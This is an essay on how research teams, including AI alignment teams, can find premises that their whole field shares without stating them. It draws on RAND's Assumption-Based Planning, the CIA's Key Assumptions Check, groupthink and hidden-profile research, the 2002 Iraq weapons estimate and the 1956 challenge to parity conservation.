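# How to find premises that a whole research field shares

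## Shared premises and why a team's own checks leave them out

Alignment research is the work of making artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Laboratories combine training methods, tests for unwanted behaviour and tools for studying what happens inside a model into plans, and every plan depends on assumptions. Teams write some of these down. For example, a team that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers will usually admit that the method needs raters who can tell a good answer from a bad one. But a team tends to leave out assumptions that the whole field shares, because nobody on the team thinks of them as assumptions.

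A shared premise is an assumption that a plan depends on and that nearly everyone in the field holds, usually without stating it. For example, a diner who upends a salt shaker over a plate assumes that the top is on tight, and so does everyone else at the table. The example comes from *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993), a report by the research institute RAND for the US Army.

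Physics has a more serious example. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to measure how fast the Earth moves through the ether, the medium that physicists then believed carried light. They split a beam of light, sent the halves along two paths at right angles, and looked for the small difference in travel time that they had calculated. They found almost none. Physicists openly discussed the ether as a hypothesis, but the calculation also assumed that time passes at the same rate for everyone, however they move. Hardly any physicist of 1887 would have thought to write that assumption down. Albert Einstein abandoned it in 1905.

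A self-check is any procedure a team uses to list and examine the assumptions of its own plan. One of the best-known comes from military planning and another from intelligence analysis.

### Assumption-Based Planning

RAND analysts developed Assumption-Based Planning around the end of the Cold War, when the Army's habit of extrapolating present trends into one likely future had stopped making sense. The method starts from an existing plan and has five steps. Planners list the plan's important assumptions, meaning those that would force a significant change to the plan if they were false. They then ask which of these could plausibly fail within the period the plan covers. For each vulnerable assumption, they define signposts (events that would show it weakening), shaping actions (which help to keep it true, or to make it fail where that would be welcome) and hedging actions (which prepare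 the organisation for its failure).

Dewar's 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning*, which has the same title as the report, illustrates the steps with a plan for dinner on a restaurant patio. The plan assumes dry weather, so the forecast is a signpost. Phoning for a reservation is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow the neighbour's car in case one's own breaks down is a hedge. The host may also be assuming, without thinking about it, that the guest eats seafood, and neither the forecast nor the reservation would reveal a mistake there.

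All the later steps work only on what the first one yields, so Dewar and colleagues carefully define an assumption as an assertion about some characteristic of the future that underlies an organisation's operations or plans. They deliberately left truth out of the definition because people disagree about which of their beliefs are facts. "The Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks" reads like a fact, but it is a judgment because whoever wrote it had to count the tanks indirectly. Some officers would call the claim that the Russian army will be the main military threat to the United States a judgment, while others would argue vehemently that it is a fact. Dewar and colleagues tell planners to look above all for judgments that have "ossified into 'facts'" in an organisation's thinking, because these carry the greatest chance of serious disruption.

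They also divide assumptions into explicit and implicit ones. An implicit assumption is either unrecognised, meaning that its holders do not know they are making it, or suppressed, meaning that they know of it but do not state it. Their examples of both kinds come from a draft of future Army doctrine, the AirLand Battle-Future Umbrella Concept. Its writers assumed without noticing that the United States would have at least parity with any enemy in long-range weapons. They also knowingly assumed, but did not state, that there would still be a separate Army 15 years on. Groupthink, Irving Janis's name for a close group putting agreement ahead of weighing alternatives, keeps people from saying what they already suspect. A frank colleague can correct that, but cannot point out a premise that he shares and has never noticed, so unrecognised assumptions need a different remedy.

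The report's main worked example uses the same doctrine. RAND analysts who had not written the plan collected the documents issued up to September 1990, interviewed the development team at Fort Leavenworth in Kansas, and identified about two dozen assumptions. After discussion with the plan's authors, they settled on a final list of 23, of which 15 were explicit in the documents and eight were implicit. Dewar and colleagues print a sample of the list and remark that only the implicit examples in it arguably meet their test of importance. The assumption that American long-range weapons will work in battle is an example of one that arguably meets the test. If it is false, the concept is in serious trouble, and the documents did not discuss what to do then.

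The analysts looked for such premises in sentences of the plan that recorded a choice. If an army stresses offensive operations over defensive ones, its planners must believe something about the world that makes this the right choice, and an analyst can ask what it is. A promise to produce the highest-quality soldiers reveals no such premise, because no army would choose to produce the worst.

This way of searching misses premises that a whole field holds, because no planner ever chose them over an alternative and so the plan contains no choice for an analyst to trace back to them. RAND's analysts could ask about parity in long-range weapons because they could imagine losing it. But they and the Army's doctrine writers all worked in the same American defence world, and nobody was there to raise what both groups took for granted. The analysts also agreed the list with the people who wrote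 the plan, who therefore had a say over any entry that struck them as absurd. The 23 assumptions are only those this group was able to see, and nobody knows what fraction of the whole they represent. Dewar and colleagues accept that planners cannot know when they have found every assumption. They rely on repetition, keeping each entry on the list for the next planning cycle so that the list grows. That should catch what people missed through haste, but it works less well for what the same people cannot see at all.

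Nine years later, with more cases to draw on, Dewar wrote that a typical application turns up at least one or two implicit assumptions that the plan depends on heavily and that could fail, often to the planners' amazement. In late 2000 his team suggested to the head of planning at a manufacturing company that its plans assumed a continuing economic boom. He seemed taken aback, which surprised the team. The market fell before the company had properly considered a downturn. Dewar also explains how an organisation can lose sight of its assumptions over time. It carries out a successful plan, forgets the assumptions that made it work, and builds them into its routines until they become unchallengeable because everyone accepts them.

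Dewar's evidence is his own account, as a developer of the method, of his clients, many of them confidential. He doesn't compare them with planners who used another method. Still, in each story visitors noticed the hidden assumption. Dewar advises planners to hand over their list with the caveat that these are all the assumptions they could think of, because a fresh observer will then add what had seemed too obvious to include.

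### The Key Assumptions Check

Intelligence analysts have a shorter procedure with the same aim. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, an unclassified 2009 handbook, includes it among a dozen techniques for testing analysts' judgments. The group writes its current conclusion where everyone can see it, then lists every premise, stated or unstated, that must be true for the conclusion to hold. For each premise, the group asks why it must be true and whether it would stay true under other conditions. Finally, the group keeps only the premises the conclusion needs and notes what information would undermine them.

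The primer illustrates this with the 2002 Washington-area sniper attacks. The working theory was that the sniper was a lone white man with military training in a white van. The theory looks much less solid when it is split into separate assumptions, and the primer's analysis warns against excluding suspects who are not white, but still rates it highly likely that the sniper was acting alone. The police arrested two people, both black, in a blue car. The check identified the assumption of a lone sniper, but the analysts then judged it by the same precedents that had suggested it.

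A later version of the technique, by Beebe and Pherson (2015), makes some allowance for this. The group that brainstorms the assumptions should include outsiders, according to the summary on the wiki page *Key Assumptions Check*. The step takes up one line, and its success depends on whom the organisers invite.

The closest thing to an audit of whether the technique works is a 2016 RAND report, *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, which found very little evidence. Artner, Girven and Bruce interviewed managers, analysts and specialists in method during 2014 and concluded that no agency was routinely measuring whether such techniques improved analysis. The few earlier experiments were dated and had mixed results. In one pair of experiments, structured testing of hypotheses markedly improved analysts' accuracy in the first but did little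 in the second. In another experiment, a technique for comparing rival hypotheses reduced confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence that fits what one already believes, but only among participants with no professional background in intelligence. None of the experiments the review describes tested an assumptions check.

The three researchers also ran a small pilot study of finished intelligence reports. The table shows what they read.

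| Documents | Number read | Used a structured technique | Built around an assumptions check |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA intelligence assessments, two weeks of July 2014 | 29 | 6 | 1 |
| National Intelligence Council products, July 2014 | 14 | 4 (two only in a box or appendix) | 0 |
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency papers, 2013, on four issues | 20 | 8 | 0 |

Only one assessment was built around an assumptions check. Its writers started with a widely shared judgment and identified four assumptions beneath it. For each assumption, they weighed the evidence on both sides, noted gaps, worked out the consequences if it were wrong, and asked whether it had once been true but no longer was. The reviewers thought well of this assessment. More generally, they judged that papers using structured techniques covered a wider range of outcomes than the rest, most of which projected present conditions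 into the future and did not question the consensus they started from.

These are reviewers' impressions of a sample that they call too small for firm conclusions. Analysts may also have checked their assumptions early in a project and left no trace in the final text, although Artner and colleagues thought this unlikely in most cases, since almost all the CIA papers included notes on how the work was done. The reviewers did not examine accuracy. So the Key Assumptions Check has a sensible rationale but almost no record of measured results. The pilot could not have shown whether the check uncovers premises that a whole service shares, because the reviewers had no independent list of such premises to compare with. All three also had expertise in intelligence analysis, so they may have shared some of those premises.

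### Why an incomplete list looks complete

An experiment on cars that will not start gives reason to doubt that a careful reader would notice if something large were missing from a team's list.

A fault tree is a diagram that engineers use to break a failure down into its possible causes. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein drew one for a car that fails to start. It had six main branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief or vandalism) and a seventh for "all other problems". They asked people to imagine 100 occasions when a car would not start and estimate how many fell under each branch. People who saw the full tree put 7.8 of the 100 under "all other problems" on average.

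Other people saw the tree with three of the main branches removed. The causes on those branches now belonged under "all other problems", and the estimates from the full tree show how much that branch should have grown. With the starting system, ignition and mischief missing, it should have risen from 7.8 to 46.8, but people gave it 14.0. A second group saw a tree without the battery, the fuel system and the other engine problems, and gave "all other problems" 22.7 when the right figure was 61.1. Most of the missing weight went to the branches that were still shown. Asking people to consider specifically how much the tree left out did not close the gap.

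The researchers then tested professional car mechanics. The mechanics' estimate for "all other problems" was 6.0 with the full tree. It should have risen to 44.1 with the pruned tree, but it rose only to 21.5. The mechanics did better than the general public but still missed more than half of what the pruning had removed, even though they worked on cars every day.

Hirt and Castellan (1988) reasonably objected in *Probability and Category Redefinition in the Fault Tree Paradigm* that some people may have stretched the remaining labels to cover the missing causes, for example by filing a flat battery under "starting system". If so, part of the shift to the visible branches reflects a sensible reading of the diagram. That would make the effect smaller, but it wouldn't explain why the mechanics, who know what a starting system is, also fell short.

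Like the pruned tree, a list of assumptions leaves things out, and a reader has to judge how much. The experiment suggests that readers will underestimate the omissions, and that expertise helps only in part. A team that checks its own plan is in one respect worse off than the mechanics. The mechanics knew about every cause that the experimenters had cut and would have recalled it at once if reminded, but nobody on the team could remind the others of a premise they all share.

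Dewar's caveat, "all we could think of", gives readers a reason to look for causes the paper leaves out. On this evidence, it should help more when the reader knows of a missing cause than as a general plea to be thorough.

### Related ideas

Several literatures have names for what people rely on without noticing, and the names are not interchangeable.

Frame blindness is failing to notice that one is looking at a problem in a particular way that leaves things out. The term comes from Russo and Schoemaker's *Decision Traps* (1989), a book for managers. The book describes people who solve the wrong problem because, with little thought, they have adopted a mental framework that hides the best options or important objectives. A frame is broader than a premise because it determines which questions come up at all. A team can therefore list every assumption behind its answer and never ask whether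 it was working on the right question.

The phrase "unknown known" has at least two uses. In 2002 Donald Rumsfeld, then US secretary of defense, told reporters that there are known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns. In *What Rumsfeld Doesn't Know That He Knows About Abu Ghraib* (2004), the philosopher Slavoj Žižek replied that Rumsfeld had left out the fourth combination, unknown knowns. Žižek used the term for disavowed beliefs and practices that people pretend not to know about, even though their public values rest on them. The pretending makes these similar to suppressed assumptions, although Žižek, who draws on psychoanalysis, also has the unconscious in mind.

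Risk analysts use the phrase in a plainer sense. In *A New Perspective on How to Understand, Assess and Manage Risk and the Unforeseen*, Aven and Krohn (2014) apply it to events that the people who made a risk assessment did not know of but somebody else did. A loose definition, something known or relied on but not recognised as such, covers both senses. Aven and Krohn's version is more useful for anyone organising a check, since it implies that somebody already knows the missing item and the job is to find that person.

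Michael Polanyi summed up what he called tacit knowledge in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) by saying that we can know more than we can tell. His standard example is that most people can pick out an acquaintance's face among thousands but cannot say how they do it. Experienced researchers judge in much the same way whether an experiment is worth running or a result looks wrong. Polanyi held that all explicit knowledge depends on tacit knowledge, and he did not see it as a defect to clear up. If he was right, a team that checks its own plan cannot write down everything the plan relies on.

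In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn describes a paradigm as an achievement that a scientific community accepts as its model of good work, together with the commitments that come with it. Students absorb it by solving standard problems, and Kuhn stressed that scientists can share a paradigm without agreeing on, or even attempting, a full statement of its rules. Researchers therefore acquire shared premises in training, along with the skills that make them competent, and have seldom had occasion to defend them. Kuhn also observed that the people who invent a new paradigm have almost always been very young or very new to the field. He did not count cases, and there are exceptions, but the remark suggests asking people who have not had the same training to help find these premises.

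### Longino on background assumptions

The philosopher Helen Longino developed that hint into an argument in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990). She starts from the claim that data support a hypothesis only in combination with background assumptions about what the data are evidence of. One of her examples is the chipped stones that archaeologists find near early human remains. Researchers who assumed that men's hunting drove human evolution read them as hunting weapons, while those who thought women's gathering was central read them as tools for digging up and preparing plants. The stones alone don't show which reading is right, and a researcher who holds either assumption will think her reading comes straight from the evidence.

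Longino argues that the objectivity of science comes from scientists criticising one another's assumptions, rather than from the care of any single scientist. They can do this as long as their assumptions differ. When everyone in a community holds the same assumption, it becomes invisible and escapes criticism until someone who does not share it explains the phenomena without it. Her example is Einstein's account of the Michelson–Morley experiment.

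Einstein was a trained physicist, yet he met Longino's condition, which concerns what a person takes for granted rather than their employer or degree. An independent reviewer, someone outside the team or organisation but trained in the same field, may hold the premise as firmly as the team does. Several such reviewers are prone to correlated misses, overlooking the same things because they share training, methods or data. An outsider, someone trained in a field that does not hold the premise, meets the condition by definition. A red team, a group assigned to attack a plan or conclusion, meets it only if at least one of its members does. Someone trained in the field occasionally meets it too, but an organiser cannot know in advance who that will be, whereas they can find out which field a reviewer trained in.

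Longino's argument is philosophical, and she reports no success rate. She also requires more than a dissenter: recognised places for criticism, standards that critics and defenders both accept, a community whose beliefs change in response, and equal intellectual authority among those qualified to take part. The last two are the hardest to meet when everybody shares the premise, because a person who questions it will at first sound as though she has not understood the subject.

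## Telling silence in a team from a premise nobody sees

An organiser who suspects that a team has overlooked something needs to know why nobody has raised it. Suppose that an alignment team plans to release a model once it passes tests for unwanted behaviour. The plan assumes that the model will behave in use as it does in the tests. Two members may doubt this but keep quiet because the head of the team has already announced the plan. Or one member may remember an earlier model that behaved worse after release, while another knows that some of the test questions got into the training data, and neither thinks what they know is worth mentioning. Or it may never have occurred to anyone that the assumption could be wrong.

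All three teams look the same from outside because each reports no concerns. A team whose members are keeping quiet needs a safe way to object, and a team whose members hold different facts needs someone to put those facts together. Neither measure helps a team in which nobody doubts the premise. An anonymous survey of that team would turn up no doubts, and the organiser might wrongly find that reassuring.

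### Doubts that people keep to themselves

The best-known account of silence is Irving Janis's *Victims of Groupthink* (1972). It compares American foreign-policy failures, such as the Bay of Pigs invasion and the escalation of the Vietnam War, with successes such as the Marshall Plan, and proposes a chain of causes that *Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) sets out step by step. The chain starts with a close-knit group, which is necessary for groupthink but not sufficient. Groupthink becomes likely when the group is also under stress, with little hope of finding a better answer than the leader's, and when it is isolated, has a leader who pushes a favourite option, lacks a settled procedure for weighing choices, or draws its members from similar backgrounds.

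Under those conditions, Janis argued, members seek agreement for its own sake, and eight symptoms follow. Members feel invulnerable, trust in the group's morality, explain away warnings, stereotype their opponents, pressure dissenters, censor their own doubts and believe that everyone agrees. Some appoint themselves to keep bad news from the group. The group then considers too few options, searches badly for information and makes no plan for failure, so a bad outcome is likely.

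Aldag and Fuller reviewed the laboratory tests and found little support for the chain as a whole. In one of the earliest, Flowers (1977) trained some leaders to press for their own decision and others to invite ideas, then had them lead teams of either acquaintances or strangers in solving a school's staffing problem. Teams with open leaders suggested more solutions and used more of the available facts, but it made no difference whether the members knew each other. Leana (1985) found that members of loosely knit teams censored themselves more than members of close ones, the opposite of what Janis predicted. Moorhead and Montanari (1986) studied business students in a competitive management simulation and also found that closeness went with more dissent and less self-censorship.

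No experiment tested the full chain, and none had results that all fit it. The claim about directive leaders had the most support, although Aldag and Fuller point out that it is almost true by definition, since a leader who cuts off debate will leave options unexamined. The experiments can't refute the theory, though, because they used students with invented problems, often without the close-knit group that Janis thought essential. His supporters' case studies dealt with real decisions, but most started from a disaster and looked for the symptoms, which successful groups may also show.

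Later work has not settled the matter. Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues, in *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness*, produced poor decisions in the laboratory by giving groups a shared label and threatening their members' self-esteem. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, found hundreds of publications that cited the theory but only tens that tested it. Robert Baron concluded in *So Right It's Wrong* (2005) that the symptoms are common and appear in many groups without the conditions Janis thought necessary. If Baron is right, a checklist of symptoms is a poor diagnostic tool, because an ordinary team may show several of them.

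McCauley (1989), as summarised by Aldag and Fuller, reanalysed eight of the historical decisions Janis had studied, six of which Janis had attributed to groupthink. McCauley distinguished compliance, where people agree in public but not in private, from internalisation, where they come to believe what the group believes. He found evidence of compliance in only two of the six. So even in the standard examples of groupthink, people often had no private doubts left to hide.

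That limits what Janis's remedies can do. He advised leaders to invite objections, hold back their own preference, split the group into subgroups that meet separately, and hold a "second-chance" meeting after the first agreement. Each of these draws out an objection that a member already has or could easily form. He also suggested bringing in outside experts to challenge the group, and they can supply an objection that no member has if they do not share the premise.

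### Facts that nobody puts together

A team can also fail without fear or pressure when each member holds a different part of the evidence. Psychologists study this with a task called a hidden profile, in which the facts that favour the best choice are scattered among the members, while everyone holds the facts that favour a worse one. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) introduced the design. A textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong gives a simplified version in which three people, X, Y and Z, choose between two candidates for a post. Here it is arranged by fact.

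| Fact | Candidate it favours | Who knows it |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | A | Everyone |
| a2 | A | Only X |
| a3 | A | Only Y |
| a4 | A | Only Z |
| b1, b2 and b3 | B | Everyone |

Each member knows two good things about A and three about B, so each arrives preferring B. Together they know four good things about A but still only three about B, so they would choose A if they told each other everything.

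In the experiment, students read descriptions of candidates in a simulated political caucus and then met in groups to pick one. When every member had all the facts, 83% of groups chose the best candidate, but only 18% did when the same facts were scattered among members in a hidden profile.

Stasser and Titus proposed two reasons. People tend to mention facts that support the view they came with, and facts that everybody holds have more chances of coming up. The second effect can be strong. Suppose each member mentions any fact they hold with probability 0.3. A fact that only one person holds then has a 30% chance of coming up, while one that all three hold has a chance of 1 − (1 − 0.3)³, or about 66%. On average the group will hear about two of the three facts in favour of B and only about 1.6 of the four in favour of A, so the discussion leans towards B even though nobody is trying to steer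 it.

The finding has held up well. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies covering more than 3,000 groups. Groups mentioned far more of the facts they had in common than of the facts only one member held, by about two standard deviations. Groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups with full information. Talking through a computer instead of face to face made no difference.

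Lu and colleagues also found that groups made better decisions when they discussed more of the facts that only one member knew. *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998) had reported a similar result for three-person groups choosing the winner of a teaching award. The groups spent more of the discussion on facts that everyone already knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

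Later experiments suggest that almost half of groups would still miss the answer if they exchanged every relevant fact, because people judge new facts by whether they fit the choice they have already made. The experimenters also planted a right answer in all of these tasks, and nobody knows how often a real team's evidence is arranged as unhelpfully as it is in them.

The blog post *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively* lists several ways to help groups share information, drawn from a 2004 review by Wittenbaum and colleagues. One is to ask people before the meeting to recall what they know, which makes them more likely to mention facts that only they hold. A team checking a plan can also collect the facts in writing before anyone states a preference. This will expose a shared premise only if some member holds a fact that counts against it.

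### Premises that nobody doubts

A whole field can share a premise without anyone suppressing a doubt or withholding a fact. One cause is selection, since people who think a field's central question is misconceived seldom apply to work in it, and those already inside decide whom to hire, fund and publish. Another is training, which, as Kuhn described, passes on commitments along with skills. A third is shared tools. Teams that use the same benchmark adopt its designers' view of what counts as bad behaviour, so when several report the same result, their agreement looks more independent than it is.

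American intelligence before the 2003 invasion of Iraq shows the effect of shared tools. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), the guidance given to officers who ran human sources presupposed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The officers were to find out how much Iraq was producing and where it had hidden its stocks, but none of the guidance directed them to find out whether the weapons existed. Analysts then read the officers' reports as evidence that the weapons existed. When a source denied this, analysts and collectors assumed that the source was lying or did not know.

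The same agencies did teach people to question assumptions. New CIA analysts took an eleven-week classroom course, including two weeks on analysis, and its brochure promised to teach them to question key assumptions and consider other explanations. But the committee found no sign that anyone had applied these techniques to the central premise about Iraq. It took this as a sign that the premise was so strong that nobody had seen a need to. People who have been taught to examine assumptions can still fail to notice that they are making one.

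An organiser may not get round this by asking people to look harder at themselves, because people often fail to see their own biases. In three surveys in *The Bias Blind Spot* (Pronin, Lin and Ross, 2002), people rated themselves as less subject to various biases than the average American, their classmates in a seminar and fellow travellers at an airport. In a follow-up study, people who had rated themselves better than average read how bias could have affected that rating, and still insisted that it was accurate and objective. In the last study, people explained their test results in ways that flattered them, and thought that a peer who did this was biased but that they themselves were not.

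Pronin (2007), in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, traces the blind spot to two habits, apart from the general wish to think well of oneself. People check themselves for bias by looking inward, although bias mostly works outside awareness. They also feel that they see the world as it is, so they conclude that anyone who sees it differently must be biased. These studies concern personal biases rather than premises that a profession shares, so they apply here only by analogy. But looking inward is just as unlikely to reveal an assumption that its holder has never put into words, and the second habit suggests that a team will think an outsider who points one out is biased. A team's sincere statement that it takes nothing for granted is therefore weak evidence that it has no unseen premises.

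### The Iraq weapons estimate of 2002

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies judged in a joint National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. After the invasion, searchers found neither stockpiles nor active programmes. Investigators have since found signs of all three conditions, but they disagree about which mattered most.

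The agencies circulated a first draft on 23 September, analysts met for a day on the 25th, and the agencies approved and printed the final text on 1 October. They did not send it to peer reviewers or outside experts. The vice chairman of the council that produced the estimate told the committee's staff that outsiders would only have been an "amen chorus", because nobody held a different view.

The Senate committee blamed groupthink. Its staff, many of them former analysts, interviewed more than 200 people and concluded that the agencies had examined few alternatives, gathered information selectively, pressed members to conform or withhold criticism, and rationalised collectively. They gave detailed evidence of one-sided reading. Iraq often used front companies to buy equipment that could serve either weapons or ordinary industry. Analysts took the secrecy as a sign of a weapons purpose, although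 Iraq routinely bought harmless goods in the same way. When no clear evidence of weapons appeared, they attributed this to Iraqi concealment, for which they had no clear evidence either. United Nations inspectors returned in November 2002 and found no biological weapons work at a vaccine institute that the estimate had listed as suspect. Analysts replied that the inspectors were inexperienced and that Iraq was good at deception.

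The committee also found facts that had not reached the people who needed them. The CIA had reasons to doubt two of the main sources on Iraq's supposed mobile weapons laboratories, but most biological weapons analysts at other agencies never saw that information. The CIA also tested aluminium tubes that it believed Iraq wanted for enriching uranium, and did not invite the Department of Energy, whose analysts were the government's nuclear experts. A CIA analyst explained to the committee's staff, "We were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove". The head of the CIA said that he learned of the disagreement about the tubes only when the estimate was being drafted, although the agencies had been arguing about it since the spring of 2001.

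In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), Robert Jervis, a political scientist who had consulted for the CIA and studied the Iraq failure for the government, rejects the committee's main diagnosis, groupthink. Taken literally, he writes, the charge is "simply incorrect", because Janis's theory concerns small, tightly knit groups. Individuals did much of the work on Iraq in relative isolation, and many of the groups involved were large and kept changing. He accepts that the committee used the word loosely, to mean a general pressure to conform. But analysts disagreed openly about the tubes and about Iraq's drones, and they resisted strong pressure from the administration to report that Saddam Hussein was working with al-Qaeda. This makes it less likely that fear alone kept them quiet about weapons.

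His most useful evidence is that, as far as he could tell, every intelligence service believed Iraq had active weapons programmes, including the services of countries that opposed the war. These people never met as one group, and many had no political reason to please Washington. American commanders took measures to protect their troops from chemical and biological attack, and analysts reacted with disbelief when the searches after the war found nothing, which suggests that the belief was sincere. The agreement between services doesn't show that the belief was well founded, however. Services exchange reports, and several may have relied on the same defectors, so their agreement could be a case of correlated misses.

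Interviews can't rule out silence. A member of the committee's staff told Richard Kerr, who had led one of the CIA's internal reviews, that they had heard of analysts who felt pushed but could not find any. "Maybe they are wiser than to come talk to you," Kerr answered. In confidential interviews, Jervis heard hints that some people had been moved off the Iraq work, but nobody he spoke to blamed an error on political pressure.

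Analysts stated openly that Iraq had the weapons, but they also relied on two underlying assumptions: that Saddam's refusal to cooperate with inspectors could only mean he was hiding something, and that his aims had not changed since before the Gulf War of 1991. Jervis says that analysts were partly aware of these assumptions but never defended them, because they seemed obviously true and nearly everyone held them. Observers outside government did not question them either, though they needed no secret information to do so. It now appears that Saddam realised during the 1990s that he could not build up such weapons under sanctions and inspections.

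Each reading implies a different remedy. If the trouble was pressure to agree, managers should have encouraged dissent and used the red teams and devil's advocates the agencies already had. If it was scattered facts, the CIA should have circulated its doubts about the sources and invited the Department of Energy to the tests. On Jervis's reading, somebody had to write down the assumptions about Saddam and ask what else could explain his conduct. His refusal to cooperate was making an invasion almost certain, which was strange for a ruler whether or not he had weapons. Jervis doesn't think analysts could have solved the puzzle, but he thinks noticing it might have made them less certain.

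He also thinks better analysis would have made the agencies less certain but would not have led them to a fundamentally different conclusion, because the belief in the weapons was a reasonable reading of poor evidence. He suspects that successful estimates involve just as much agreement as failed ones. Aldag and Fuller's complaint about groupthink research also applies to the committee, which examined one failure and had no successes to compare it with.

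Jervis has the better case on the central question. Analysts argued openly about the tubes and the drones, which shows that they would speak up when they had a doubt. Foreign services agreed with them, which shows that the belief could form without a meeting in Washington. If Jervis is right, the vice chairman's remark about an amen chorus was probably accurate, but it was a poor reason to skip the review. If every available expert would have agreed, the agencies needed to look for reviewers with different assumptions.

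The diagnosis can also change as a project goes on. Jervis suspects that once people saw that the United States and Britain were committed to war, they stopped examining the evidence carefully. When one agent questioned the use of a key source shortly before the war, his superior replied that the war would happen whatever the source had said. By then at least one person had a doubt and good reason to think that voicing it was pointless.

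### Signs to look for

An organiser can test for all three conditions with one short exercise if there is a specific premise to ask about. Before the team meets, each member writes down how likely the premise is to be false, which facts bear on it, and what evidence supports it. Someone outside the team collects the answers and removes the names, because it is otherwise hard to stay anonymous in a team of six. The team then discusses the premise as usual, and the organiser compares the discussion with the written answers.

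The organiser may need to press the question about evidence, because people can usually name something. The Iraq estimate had a source for its claim that Iraq held as much as 500 tons of chemical agents, much of it added in the previous year. According to the Senate committee, the claim rested largely on an assessment that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons in the spring of 2002. That assessment rested largely on another, that a particular kind of tanker truck was a possible sign of weapons activity. At each step the analysts dropped the uncertainty of the step before. The organiser should therefore trace each answer back to an observation, and then ask whether the team would have expected to see the same thing if the premise were false.

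None of the signs is conclusive. Written and spoken answers will also match if people doubt that the written ones are anonymous, and a team can show more than one sign at once, as the agencies did.

| Sign | What it suggests | First remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous answers show doubts that nobody voices in the meeting | Silence | The leader holds back a preference, and someone with no stake in the plan presents the objections |
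| Members working separately list different facts about the premise | Unpooled facts | Put every list into one document before anyone states a view, and note who knows what |
| Nobody can name evidence for the premise, or the evidence turns out to assume it | A premise that nobody doubts | Bring in someone trained in a field that does not hold the premise |

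## Searching for shared premises from inside the field

Finding a suitable person from another field takes time, and a team can do a good deal before it calls anyone in. Physicists and alignment researchers have both caught premises of their own fields, and the way they did it suggests a procedure that a small team can follow:

1. Write each step of the plan as an inference: the evidence, the conclusion, and the linking sentence that must be true for one to support the other.
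2. For each linking sentence, name the result that last tested it.
3. Before a new experiment produces results, have everyone record what they expect.
4. When a result surprises everyone, work out what they had all been assuming.
5. Compare the textbook the team learned from with one that a rival school uses.

### Writing each step as an inference

The alignment team's plan to release a model once it passes its tests probably goes straight from the evidence (the model passed) to the decision (release it). The inference also needs the premise that the model will behave in use as it did in the tests. That premise needs its own support. For example, the tests must cover the kinds of misbehaviour that matter, and the team must release the same version it tested.

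To find the linking sentence, a team can ask how the evidence could be true while the conclusion is false. If the team can describe such a case, the assumption that rules it out is a premise of the plan.

This method finds some premises that Assumption-Based Planning misses, because an inference can have a gap even where no planner made a choice. But someone still has to notice the gap. A physicist in 1887 who wrote out Michelson and Morley's calculation would have treated the step from distances and speeds to travel times as plain arithmetic, even though that step relied on the premise about time.

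### Naming the result that last tested it

For each linking sentence, the team writes down the experiment that last tested it, what systems the experimenters used, and what they would have seen if the sentence were false. The physicists Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen Ning Yang did this in 1956 for a principle that nearly every physicist accepted.

The principle was parity conservation, which means that the mirror image of any process that can happen in nature can also happen. Eugene Wigner brought the idea into quantum mechanics in 1927. Franklin (2005), in *The Violation of Parity Conservation*, quotes two physicists who wrote that it quickly became a "sacred cow".

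By the mid-1950s, parity conservation, the premise that the laws of physics are unchanged by mirror reflection, conflicted with the evidence on two particles, the tau and the theta. They had the same mass and lifetime, which suggested that they were one particle, but they decayed into products of opposite parity, so under parity conservation they had to be two. Lee and Yang saw that the puzzle could be solved if the weak interaction, which causes these decays and radioactive beta decay, did not conserve parity. According to NIST, the American standards institute, they set out in the spring of 1956 to examine all the evidence critically. Lee and Yang (1956), in *Question of Parity Conservation in Weak Interactions*, found strong support for parity conservation in electromagnetism and in the strong interaction, which holds the atomic nucleus together, but described it as "only an extrapolated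 hypothesis" for the weak interaction.

Lee and Yang explained why the seemingly plentiful evidence for parity conservation did not show whether the weak interaction obeyed it. The most precise check came from the neutron. If parity conservation fails somewhere, each nuclear state contains a small fraction, F², of the opposite parity, and the neutron acquires a slight separation of electric charge. Experimenters had looked for this separation and found none, which put F² below about 3 × 10⁻¹³. But the weak interaction is so feeble that it could violate parity conservation and still produce an F² of only about 10⁻²⁴, far too small for the experiment to detect.

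Beta decay, in which a nucleus emits an electron, involves the weak interaction directly, and physicists had studied it for decades. Lee and Yang wrote out the theory with one set of constants, C, for the part of the interaction that is unchanged by mirror reflection and another, C′, for a part that is not. In the kinds of measurement that supplied most of what physicists knew about beta decay, the two sets contributed separately, as terms in |C|² and |C′|², and nobody could tell their contributions apart. To find out whether C′ was zero, someone had to measure a quantity containing the product CC′. That product appears only in quantities that change sign under mirror reflection, such as the direction in which electrons leave a nucleus relative to the nucleus's spin.

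Few physicists expected a test to contradict the principle. Wolfgang Pauli said he was ready to bet a very large sum on it, Richard Feynman made a bet, and Felix Bloch offered to bet his hat. According to the American Physical Society's *October 1956* (2022), the first results from an experiment led by Chien-Shiung Wu arrived two days after Pauli put his scepticism in writing.

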